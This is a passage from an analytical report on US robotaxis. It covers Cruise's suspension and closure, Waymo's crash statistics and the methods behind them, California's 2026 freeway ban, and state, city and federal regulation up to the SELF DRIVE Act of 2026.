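Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but no evidence that Cruise had meant to deceive them. The firm was working for Cruise and General Motors and interviewed no regulators. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation.

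### Suspension, penalties and closure

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. It declared the cars unsafe for public operation and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless service in every other city, although California's order did not apply there. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded to collisions. Vogt resigned, and in December the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

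The penalties were small compared with Cruise's losses. Cruise paid $112,500 to settle with the utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine under its agreement with prosecutors. The total of about $2.1 million was less than 0.1% of the roughly $2.7 billion Cruise lost in 2023.

During 2024 Cruise resumed driving in Phoenix, Dallas and Houston with people at the wheel, but never restarted a driverless service. On December 10 General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. It moved the work to driver assistance for its own cars, as Ford had done two years earlier.

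### Why Cruise closed and Waymo did not

The technical fault explains the woman's worst injuries better than it explains Cruise's closure, because Cruise changed the software within weeks. The firefighters' reports and the stuck cars suggest wider weaknesses, but the DMV already knew about those in August, when it only halved the fleet.

The incomplete disclosure probably turned a restriction into a suspension. Koopman calls it arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down its operations. Stanford CIS (2024) objects to talk of "rebuilding" trust because it implies that Cruise had some to lose, and asks instead what the company must do to earn it. The fire department had never trusted the cars. Regulators, though, had relied on Cruise's own account of the cars' performance, and after October they had good reason to stop.

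Neither explanation accounts for the 14 months that followed. Texas still allowed driverless cars, but Cruise did not resume running them there. It may have feared NHTSA's investigation or another crash, so regulation or public opinion could still have been the obstacle. But General Motors could have kept funding Cruise while it improved its cars and won back its permits. It chose not to, and cost is the most direct explanation. The crash had made that cost harder to justify by adding at least a year without driverless revenue, while Waymo moved further ahead.

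Like Cruise, Waymo operated in San Francisco under the same two agencies and appeared in the fire department's log. The commission let Waymo expand to Los Angeles in March 2024, and in June the company opened its San Francisco service to everyone. California's rules alone therefore did not stop a robotaxi company, at least one that had avoided a crash like Cruise's. Waymo had also run less risk of such a crash because it had fewer cars on the road. In August 2023 it was running about 100 of its 250 San Francisco cars, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise, Waymo Face Pivotal Vote in San Francisco*, while Cruise had up to 300 on the streets at night. Waymo's disputes with the DMV continued, and the agency barred its driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, as Nusca reported.

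Waymo was expensive too, but its parent, Alphabet, could afford it more easily. Cruise's loss in 2023 equaled more than a quarter of General Motors' net profit of about $10 billion. Alphabet earned about $74 billion that year, and in 2024 it led a $5.6 billion investment in Waymo.

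## How safe robotaxis have proved, and where they still fail, 2024 to 2026

After Cruise closed, Waymo was the only American company that published enough driverless mileage to compare with human driving. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or a death. In November California nevertheless barred the cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order concerned freeway driving by cars that had not yet hit anyone, and Waymo's crash figures cover only ordinary streets.

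### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Raw crash counts are a poor measure of safety. Companies running automated cars reported 927 crashes to NHTSA in 12 months, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Many such crashes are trivial. In 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed every vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour. Human drivers rarely report such bumps, so Waymo's main comparisons with them cover only crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag.

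Its own crashes come from the reports to NHTSA, and the human ones from police records in the counties where it operates. Waymo then makes three adjustments to the human figures:

- **Unreported crashes.** NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about 32 per cent of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to include them.
- **Vehicles, not crashes.** When two human drivers collide, there is one crash but two drivers have had it. A Waymo that hits a human-driven car is usually the only Waymo involved. Waymo therefore counts every human-driven vehicle in a crash. Across the United States in 2022 there were 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles but only 1.9 crashes, so using the second number would make human drivers look much safer than they are.
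- **Location.** Crashes are more common in dense districts, where Waymo's cars do much of their driving. The company gives those districts the same weight in the human figures as they have in its own mileage.

The comparison excludes freeway driving for both robotaxis and human drivers. It cannot adjust for the time of day, because the public data on human mileage are annual averages.

Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. The correction for unreported crashes is a national estimate and may be wrong for a particular city, but without it Waymo's injury crash rate would still be 74 per cent lower than that of human drivers.

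### Checks by insurers and researchers

Waymo's staff published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, with results for the first 7.1 million driverless miles and later for 56.7 million. Because they were evaluating their own company's cars, studies with different methods are a useful check.

In *Rise of the machines*, a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the incident reports that companies filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. They asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each incident. The 1,692 records described only 977 separate incidents, because companies often filed several reports on the same one. The researchers removed incidents that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without a real crash, and two with missing descriptions, which left 736.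 They thought a reasonable person would or might have reported 159 of these.

Waymo's cars had 64 of the 159 crashes while driving with nobody at the wheel, over about 50 million miles. Their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Allowing for chance, the true reduction is probably between 60 and 75 per cent. The observed reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix and 71 per cent in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's cars crashed at a slightly higher rate than human drivers, but that rate is based on only two crashes.

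For injury crashes alone, the IIHS researchers found a reduction of 81 per cent, almost the same as Waymo's 82. But the two studies used very different estimates of how often people crash. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS puts it at 1.27. Correcting the IIHS figure for unreported crashes would raise it only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from location, since the IIHS used the whole urban area and Waymo gave more weight to the busy districts its cars serve. Even against the lower human rate, Waymo had about three quarters fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, so the direction of the result is secure, though its exact size depends on which human drivers the cars are compared with.

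Insurance claims provide a check that does not rely on police records. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied claims that other people made against the car or its driver, so a Waymo hit from behind at a red light would usually not count against Waymo. The first study, over 3.8 million miles, found 76 per cent fewer property damage claims than for human drivers, and no injury claims. A second, over 25 million miles, found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims. Waymo had two injury claims over that distance, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers.

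The second study also compared Waymo with people driving cars from 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment than older ones. The reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent, so Waymo's advantage does not come mainly from having newer cars.

### What critics dispute

Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same places answers part of this objection, but it doesn't show how the cars would do on a snowy road in Minnesota.

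In the IIHS study, the car was empty in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes, so there were fewer people to hurt. Of the crashes with an empty Waymo, 81 per cent damaged only property, compared with 55 per cent of those with someone inside. But a Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle also fell by 82 per cent. Empty cars can explain only part of the reduction in injuries.

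A cautious robotaxi might cause crashes by braking when the driver behind does not expect it. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were rear-end collisions, and its reduction in these was only 48 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for collisions at junctions. If Waymos provoked such crashes, other drivers should hit them from behind more often than they hit human-driven cars. The IIHS researchers found that drivers did so 40 per cent less often, but they had only 13 such crashes to study, and chance could explain the difference.

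Teoh and colleagues also caution that a crash rate below the human average does not make a car "safe", because that average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so the cars cannot yet be compared with them alone.

None of these results applies to other robotaxis. Without mileage figures for Tesla and Zoox, nobody can tell how safe their cars are compared with Waymo's. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current system of collecting data "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion.

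### How many miles would prove it

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND worked out in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Suppose deaths happen at random, at an average rate of *R* per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is then e^(−*Rn*). If the cars are no safer than people, a long drive with no deaths would be a matter of luck, and the test should make that luck very unlikely. Setting the chance at 5 per cent gives the 3N rule mentioned earlier, with N equal to 1/*R*:

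*n* = −ln(0.05) / *R* ≈ 3 / *R*

Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Injuries are much more common, so the same test for injuries takes only about 4 million miles.

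Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so they must have passed 275 million soon after the end of June 2026. But that distance is enough only if nobody has died, and Waymo's cars had been in at least two fatal crashes by the end of 2025. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In September, a motorcyclist in Tempe hit the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then struck him. Nothing suggests that either Waymo was at fault, but the human benchmark includes crashes in which the driver was not at fault, so a fair comparison has to include these two. With two deaths, the required distance rises to about 580 million miles.

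The national death rate is also the wrong comparison for Waymo, because it includes freeways and country roads. In the IIHS data, human drivers on ordinary streets in four of Waymo's cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo's two are a third of that, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer over that distance about 6 per cent of the time.

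The table compares this with the evidence from more common outcomes. Its first three rows follow from Waymo's published rates, and its last row uses the IIHS data. The ranges allow for chance variation in Waymo's count but not for errors in the human benchmark.

| Outcome over 271 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | 79% to 85% fewer |
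| Airbag fired in any vehicle | About 440 | About 80 | 77% to 85% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 85% to 99% fewer |
| Death | About 6 | At least 2 | From 96% fewer to 20% more |

Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to report deaths separately, and includes them with serious injuries. One more fatal crash would raise its count of deaths from two to three, while one more injury crash would change its injury rate by only about half of 1 per cent. It can be inferred, though not yet shown, that a car that never speeds, drinks or gets distracted should also have fewer deaths, because these cause many fatal crashes.

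To support its safety claims, Waymo simulated real fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, putting its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The simulations are useful evidence about familiar kinds of crash, but they cannot reveal new kinds that only a computer would cause, such as when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

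The mileage also combines several versions of the software. Strictly, each major update starts with no safety record, and Waymo would never drive 275 million miles before changing the software again. Regulators have to assume that the new version is at least as good as the last, and rely on the company's own tests to support that assumption.

### Failures that do not show up as crashes

Injury rates do not include incidents in which a robotaxi breaks the law, blocks a street or frightens a road crew without injuring anyone.

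American drivers must stop when a school bus halts with its red lights flashing, because children may be about to cross. The Austin school district recorded Waymos passing stopped buses at least 19 times between August and early December 2025. Waymo updated its software in November and recalled about 3,000 cars in December, but the district recorded more violations after the update. The NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026. The cars hit nobody, so the violations don't appear in Waymo's crash figures.

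Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and surveys of bus drivers suggest they do so tens of millions of times a year. A fault in Waymo's software affects the whole fleet, but an update can fix every car at once, while a fine may correct only one driver. Waymo's first update did not fix the fault in Austin.

A Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica that January. The child was nine and had minor injuries, according to Teoh and colleagues, and the case counts as one minor injury in the crash figures. The NTSB is investigating. Waymo said that the child ran out from behind a parked car and that its car braked from about 17 miles an hour to less than 6 before the impact. It estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour. That estimate assumes the human would have been going just as fast, but a careful driver might have already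 slowed down on seeing children and double-parked cars outside a school.

Some failures involve many cars at once. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out traffic lights over much of the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and said they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that a car could go. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and cars waited in junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended the service that evening and later changed the software so that the cars would need less help in a power cut.

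One remote assistant for every 43 cars can be enough on an ordinary day, when requests for help arrive at different times. If one car in ten asked for help at the same moment, each assistant would have more than four cars waiting. An average over millions of ordinary miles doesn't capture this risk, which arises when the same event confuses many cars at once. An earthquake would cause the same problem when ambulances most needed clear streets.

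The crash figures include collisions in which someone drives into a stopped Waymo, but not delays to fire engines stuck behind one. San Francisco's fire department began logging such delays in 2022. Emergency officials can now declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave, under rules described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

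### The closed freeway lanes

Waymo began taking passengers on Californian freeways in November 2025. It eventually offered freeway trips in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Freeways are simpler than city streets in most respects, since they have no junctions, cyclists or parked cars. Roadworks are an exception, and VaMP could not handle them in the 1990s either. The car's stored map shows a closed lane as open, so the software has to detect the closure from cones, signs and flashing arrows. The cones may be far enough apart for a car to pass between them. At 65 miles an hour the car covers about 95 feet a second, so it must detect the closure early enough to change lanes.

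On May 18, 2026, Waymos drove into active construction zones on Bay Area freeways. The company stopped its freeway service nationwide, and California's DMV imposed restrictions. In June Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis (Miller 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Some of the cars had driven past ramp-closure signs (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The recall report described more than a dozen cases in which cars entered closed work zones. Waymo changed its software and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

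The problem returned in the autumn. On November 5, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, three Waymos entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day a Waymo on Interstate 280 met a traffic break, in which police cars weave across the lanes to slow everyone behind them. The Waymo tried to pass the police cars, and an officer swerved in front to make it slow down. A video of the encounter spread widely.

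The California DMV issued its order restricting Waymo's freeway operations on November 11 and made it public six days later. The agency told KQED that the hazard was "recurring incursions" into zones where people and machines were working, which had continued despite the restrictions and corrections made after May (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*). The order changed Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). It did not affect ordinary streets.

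Waymo then also stopped driverless freeway rides in Arizona, Texas and Florida, where California's order did not apply. It called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and pointed out that nobody had been hurt on Route 101.

On November 19 Waymo filed two more recalls, covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One was for cars that might enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving along it. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counted 11 cases in the filing of cars entering closed lanes. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the other was for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report that Waymo had already sent out an update for the hand-signal problem.

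At the start of December, Waymo had no final fix for its cars' problem with closed lanes, and its driverless cars remained off all freeways. It was still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The DMV wanted proof that the cars could reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and it had set no date for a decision.

### Whether California was right

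Waymo's defenders can argue that the regulator reacted to a few rare events in a fleet that is much safer than the human drivers around it. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem. Human drivers also go through cones, and about 900 people a year die in crashes at American roadworks, but no state closes its freeways to human drivers in response. A ban also creates risks, because some passengers will switch to a human driver and others will spend longer on city streets, where crashes are more common per mile.

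Jonathan Adkins, who heads the state highway safety officials' association, GHSA, had made a similar argument in July, when the IIHS published its study. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complained that people expect automated cars to be flawless while accepting human drivers' deadly record. Smart Cities Dive reported that he wanted the technology judged on "consistent data collected over millions of miles", not on a single viral video.

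There are no such data for freeways. Waymo's figures of 82 and 95 per cent exclude them, and the company says it has driven too few freeway miles to make a comparison. A good record on city streets is some evidence of general competence, but it cannot show that the cars recognize a closed lane at 65 miles an hour, which several of them recently failed to do.

The absence of injuries is also weak evidence of safety. If each entry into a closed lane carries the same chance of hitting a worker or a machine, 11 entries without a collision rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a chance higher than about 24 per cent. The real figure is probably much lower, but a regulator could not establish that from 11 entries, and the number of entries would grow with the fleet. Road workers are most at risk, and they did not choose to take part.

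The repetition counts against Waymo more than the number of entries. Human drivers each judge a closure separately, but three Waymo cars went into the same closure on Route 101, probably because they were all running the same software. This happened after a recall, a two-month pause and a set of corrections meant to prevent it. Torchinsky (2026), in *Waymo Is Taking Their Cars Off All US Highways*, argues that driving requires understanding more than the rules of the road and the physics of a moving car. For example, a driver who has never heard of a traffic break can still guess that a police officer swerving across every lane wants people to stay behind.

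California's regulator seems to have caught a real fault in how Waymo's software handled perception and planning on freeways. Its order was narrow and left Waymo free to keep driving where its record was good. Waymo also stopped freeway driving in Arizona, Texas and Florida, which had not told it to stop, and this supports the view that the fault was real. The company may have been trying to avoid trouble with NHTSA or another video, but it had also told NHTSA that it did not yet have a final fix. If California had withdrawn the order the next day, the cars would probably have stayed off the freeways until the software was better.

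The defenders' argument is stronger when applied to how long the ban might last. The DMV has not said how rarely Waymo's cars must enter closed lanes before they may return to the freeway, and nobody has measured how often human drivers make the same mistake. If people made it once in a million freeway miles and Waymo once in five million, keeping the cars off the freeway would hold them to a stricter standard than human drivers. To make that case, Waymo would have to publish its freeway mileage and the number of these mistakes, as it already publishes mileage and crashes for city streets.

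## Where American states and cities allow or refuse them, 2011 to 2026

California's freeway order addressed a specific fault in cars that already had permission to drive. New York, Boston and Washington, D.C., have not allowed driverless taxis, while Texas let companies run them for nearly nine years without a licence. In the friendlier states, driverless services followed quickly once the law allowed them.

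### Permission came years before the service

Nevada passed the first state law on self-driving cars in June 2011, after Google lobbied for it. The law required the state's motor vehicle department to write rules. The first rules allowed testing with two people in the car and required a bond of at least $1 million. Google received the first test licence in May 2012, and Florida and California passed their own laws that year.

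Between 2015 and 2019 several states stopped requiring a person in the car. Arizona's governor did this by order, and the legislatures of Texas, Georgia and Florida did it by statute. Texas required only that the car be able to obey traffic law, meet federal standards, and carry insurance and a data recorder. The Texas law also barred cities from making their own rules, so Austin could not have passed an ordinance like those that northern cities later proposed.

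| State | When it allowed cars with nobody at the wheel | When Waymo opened driverless rides to the public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | August 2015 | October 2020, near Phoenix | About 5 years |
| California | April 2018, by permit | June 2024, San Francisco | About 6 years |
| Florida | July 2019 | January 2026, Miami | About 6½ years |
| Texas | September 2017 | March 2025, Austin | About 7½ years |
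| Georgia | July 2017 | June 2025, Atlanta | About 8 years |

Cruise moved faster than Waymo in California and Texas, starting driverless rides there in 2022, but it pulled out of both states in 2023. For at least five years, Waymo gained very little from having permission in a friendly state.

California required more of companies than any other state in the table, yet Waymo opened there before it opened in Texas, Georgia or Florida. Waymo is based in California, and San Francisco is a rich market with many people who like new technology, so the company had reason to accept the paperwork. But if paperwork had been the obstacle, Waymo would have gone to Austin and Miami first.

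Waymo then spread quickly, from five metropolitan areas in mid-2025 to 15 cities during 2026. Better driving does not fully explain this growth, because Waymo had also raised a great deal of money, which paid for cars and depots as well as software. Legal changes explain very little of it, since the law had barely changed and most of the state laws Waymo relied on were already several years old.

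### Waymo and Tesla in Austin

Austin comes closest to a controlled comparison of robotaxi companies, because two have operated there under the same state law, in the same weather and with the same jury pool.

In October 2015, Google sent a blind man, Steve Mahan, alone through Austin in a small car with no steering wheel or pedals. Texas had no law on driverless cars at the time, which fits Bryant Walker Smith's argument that whatever the law does not forbid is allowed. A public service followed almost a decade later. Waymo resumed testing in the city in 2023, removed the safety drivers in March 2024 and carried only its own employees for a year. It opened to the public through Uber's app in March 2025, with nobody in the front seats from the first day.

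Tesla began carrying invited passengers in June 2025, in about a dozen cars and for a flat fare of $4.20. An employee sat in the front passenger seat and could stop the car, though Texas did not require an employee to be there. In September Tesla moved the employee to the driver's seat for trips that used motorways. In January 2026 it gave its first public rides with no employee in the car, using a few cars while the rest of the fleet still carried one.

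Tesla took seven months from its first public ride in Austin to carry passengers without a monitor, which Waymo did there from the first day of its public service. Tesla may look faster when measured from the start of local testing, but Waymo's software was already driving without anyone at the wheel in Phoenix and San Francisco when it arrived in Austin. Fleet size is a better comparison than either date. Waymo began its public service with roughly a hundred driverless cars, while Tesla still had only a handful without monitors at the start of 2026.

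State law, public opinion in Austin and the general risk of lawsuits cannot explain the difference between Tesla and Waymo, at least not directly. Tesla may have had more to lose from a death, since it sells millions of cars whose buyers would hear about it, and from August 2025 it also had a jury verdict over Autopilot to worry about. Those risks could have made it more cautious than Waymo even if its software was equally good. But Tesla had also chosen not to use lidar or detailed maps, and customers were still reporting long waits and stalled rides in 2026, which suggests its system was unfinished.

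California has stricter rules. As of early 2026 Tesla had not applied for a permit to test there without a safety driver, so the state had not refused the company one. Tesla's Bay Area ride service used human drivers with driver assistance.

### Texas starts to ask for licences

In June 2025, Texas gave up part of its hands-off approach by passing a law that requires companies to get authorization from the state's motor vehicle department to run driverless cars commercially. A group of Democratic legislators asked Tesla to delay its launch until the law took effect in September, but Tesla went ahead.

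The licensing requirement took effect in late May 2026. A company has to state that its cars can obey traffic law, record data and reach a safe stop if the automated driving system fails. It also has to give the state a plan telling police and firefighters how to recognize a car that is driving itself, contact the company's staff and move the car off the road. The department can suspend or revoke an authorization if the cars endanger the public. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) introduced the rules to local viewers with two recent incidents, in which one Waymo tried to enter a carpool lane the wrong way and another drove into floodwater.

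The new system still relies mostly on companies' own assurances. Texas does not set a driving test or require a company to prove a crash rate. The licence did not drive out the largest operator, Waymo, which was still operating there in November. The state can now stop one company without banning them all, which it could not do before.

California already had that power, and used it to approve an expansion of Waymo's service in August 2026 and to close its freeways to the company's driverless cars three months later. Both states tightened their rules after the cars had arrived, and Axios groups them together as early markets that adopted formal policies once the cars moved from pilot projects to commercial service.

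### New York, Boston and Washington

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, included a plan in her January 2026 budget proposal to let companies apply to run pilot services with no human operator, but only outside New York City. She withdrew the plan on February 19 after talks with legislators and others, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York’s Robotaxi Plan Pulled in Blow to Waymo Expansion* (2026). Waymo's city permit to test up to eight cars in Manhattan and Brooklyn with a specialist at the wheel lapsed in March.

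No Waymo had hurt anyone in New York, and any application could still have been refused under the plan, so the governor probably didn't withdraw it because of how the cars drove in her state. Legislators may have been thinking of how they drove elsewhere, since the news that winter included the cars passing school buses in Austin and the blackout in San Francisco. But the New York Taxi Workers Alliance had been campaigning against robotaxis to protect its members' income.

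Massachusetts has no statute that clearly allows a car to drive with nobody in it. On Smith's reading, this might mean that it is allowed, but Waymo has assumed that it is not and says the state would have to legalize driverless cars before the company could offer rides in them in Boston. In 2025, after Waymo had mapped the city using cars driven by people, Boston councillors proposed an ordinance that would require a human safety operator in every self-driving car and a study of the effect on jobs before any commercial service could start. Teamsters and ride-hailing drivers spoke in favour of it at the hearing.

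Washington, D.C., has required a human driver who can take control since 2012, when it passed its first law on self-driving cars. Waymo has tested in the city with specialists at the wheel, and in 2025 it announced that it intended to carry passengers there in 2026. In July 2026 the council was considering a bill to allow robotaxis. Axios reports that the bill would cap their number and tax them 15 cents a mile to discourage empty cars from circling.

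The tax would not keep any operator out, since a car that drives two miles to collect a passenger and then four miles to the destination would owe 90 cents on a fare that might be $20. The cap could matter much more, because mapping a city and staffing a depot costs about as much for 50 cars as for 500. The Teamsters opposed the bill despite the tax and the cap.

### A human monitor in Minneapolis

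In the spring of 2026, Minnesota legislators from both parties agreed that the state needed rules for self-driving cars. They could not agree on how safe the cars were or on their effect on the local economy, and the bill died. That left the cities to act, although nobody was sure they had the legal power.

The Minneapolis council chose to require a human monitor in every driverless ride-hailing car. According to MPR News' *Waymo robotaxi regulation up for Minneapolis City Council vote* (2026), the monitor would need a driving licence and earn at least the minimum wage, and the rule would start in October 2027. Robin Wonsley, one of the councillors behind it, argued that automation had a record of displacing workers. Others wanted the extra year to study the cars. Opponents cited the cars' economic benefits and their value to disabled passengers, some of whom have had human drivers refuse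 to carry their service animals.

Employing a monitor removes most of the commercial reason to run a driverless taxi. If the monitor earns $16 an hour and the car makes two trips an hour, wages alone add $8 to each trip, while a ride with a human driver costs roughly $15. Waymo has one remote assistant on duty for every 43 cars, and the ordinance would require 43 more people for those cars. The mayor, Jacob Frey, called the ordinance "a back door ban".

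The ordinance passed committee by 7 votes to 4 on September 29, and the full council approved it on October 1. Frey vetoed it and explained the decision on television the next day (Longworth, 2026, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*). He wanted the state to set the rules and feared that the ordinance would provoke the state into overriding the city.

On October 15 the council tried to override the veto but got only seven of the nine votes it needed, with five against (CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*). Supporters said they would try again, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). That week, neighbouring St. Paul's council asked its planning commission to study safety, data-sharing and protection for workers.

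Minneapolis still had no driverless service after the veto. Waymo had been testing there since the previous winter with people at the wheel and had not said when it would take passengers. Snow may be one reason. The ordinance would have stopped a service that did not yet exist, so it is weak evidence of what was holding the company back that autumn, though it could well discourage the investment needed for a launch.

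### The drivers' case

The Teamsters union, whose members include lorry, delivery and warehouse workers, has led the opposition in much of the country. Between January and early May 2026, labour groups tied to the Teamsters or to the union federation AFL-CIO blocked pro-developer proposals in at least eight states, including New York, Virginia, Oregon and Maryland, according to Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026). Axios also lists failed bills in Minnesota, Missouri, Washington and Illinois.

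A Teamsters spokesperson told Bloomberg Government that the union would fight any bill that did not both require human operators and let local communities set their own rules. Requiring operators would protect jobs directly, while local control would give drivers more chances to block self-driving cars, because a company that had persuaded a legislature would still have to persuade each city council.

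Robotaxis replace few Teamsters, since most ride-hailing drivers are independent and belong to no union. The union is more concerned about freight. If a state accepts that a driverless car is safe enough for passengers, it will find it harder to insist on a driver in a lorry. The Teamsters twice got California's legislature to pass a bill requiring a human in heavy driverless lorries, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2023 and 2024. By August 2026 the dispute over lorries had reached the courts, according to *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026).

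The argument about jobs is the best example of an obstacle that engineers cannot remove, because it does not depend on how well the cars drive. It does not by itself justify requiring a human monitor in every car. A city that wants to protect drivers from a sudden loss of income could tax each robotaxi mile and pay them the money, which would cost passengers less than employing monitors. Drivers have reason to distrust that offer, because future payments would depend on the next budget, whereas a monitor's job would be required by law.

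Cities have a stronger case for local control than it may appear from the lobbying. They run the fire engines that self-driving cars have blocked, and San Francisco found in 2023 that it could do little about the cars. The counter-argument is that a metropolitan area may contain dozens of municipalities, and a car that is legal on only one side of a street cannot offer much of a service. Texas and Florida dealt with this by taking the decision away from cities.

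Some of the pressure for restrictions has also come from within the industry. Axios reports that Uber, which sells Waymo rides in Austin and Atlanta, has lobbied for laws requiring networks that mix robotaxis with human drivers. Such laws would slow Waymo down while Uber pursues its own plans. Labour opposition did not decide every case. In Minnesota, legislators also disagreed about safety, and nobody knows how many would have voted for driverless cars without the unions' involvement. *Virginia doesn't have driverless cars yet* (Pope, 2026) reports that the state's legislators expect to take up the subject in 2027.

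### How the 2017 federal bill failed

Congress could have overridden most of these decisions, and in 2017 it seemed about to. The House of Representatives unanimously passed the first SELF DRIVE Act that September. The bill would have let each maker exempt as many as 100,000 cars a year from federal standards, up from 2,500, and barred states and cities from imposing "unreasonable restrictions" on self-driving cars.

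A companion bill, the AV START Act, cleared its Senate committee without a dissenting vote. Its sponsors hoped to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that saves days of debate but lets a single senator block a bill. The Eno Center for Transportation, a research group, describes how that plan came apart over three main issues:

- **Preemption.** Cities and safety groups feared that the bill would take away their power over driverless cars before the federal government had written any standards to replace local rules. Even one of the bill's sponsors, Gary Peters, asked for a clearer statement that states could still enforce traffic law.
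- **Arbitration.** Trial lawyers opposed forced arbitration of passengers' injury claims.
- **Trucking.** Democrats would not accept any provision covering lorries, because of the threat to drivers' jobs.

Dianne Feinstein of California led the opposition. In March 2018, the month of the Tempe crash, she and four other senators published a letter of objections. In December the sponsors offered a new draft with deadlines for federal standards and clearer wording on preemption and liability. They also inserted the word "passenger" throughout to reassure unions that the bill did not cover lorries. Feinstein and two of her allies still refused to support it. An attempt to attach the bill to a spending measure failed while the Senate was fighting over money for a border wall.

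The Senate dispute was only partly about whether the cars were ready. Arbitration and trucking would have divided senators even if every prototype had driven perfectly. Preemption did raise the question of readiness, because senators were being asked to remove local protections without evidence that the cars were safe. Supporters also ran out of time. The bill needed unanimous consent, so a single senator could block it, and its failure does not show that a majority opposed it. Later versions, including one in 2021, also failed.

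### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

Bob Latta, the Ohio Republican who introduced the 2017 bill, introduced another in February 2026. The new bill, published by Bill Sponsor as *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), has three main parts.

The first is a safety case, a document showing that an automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk. No company could sell or introduce a system without one. The document would have to cover the system's operating conditions, sensors and backup equipment, and explain how the maker decided that the system performs well enough. It would also have to show that the system can detect pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses, obey local traffic law and bring the car to a safe stop. NHTSA would have until September 30, 2027, to turn this requirement into a formal standard.

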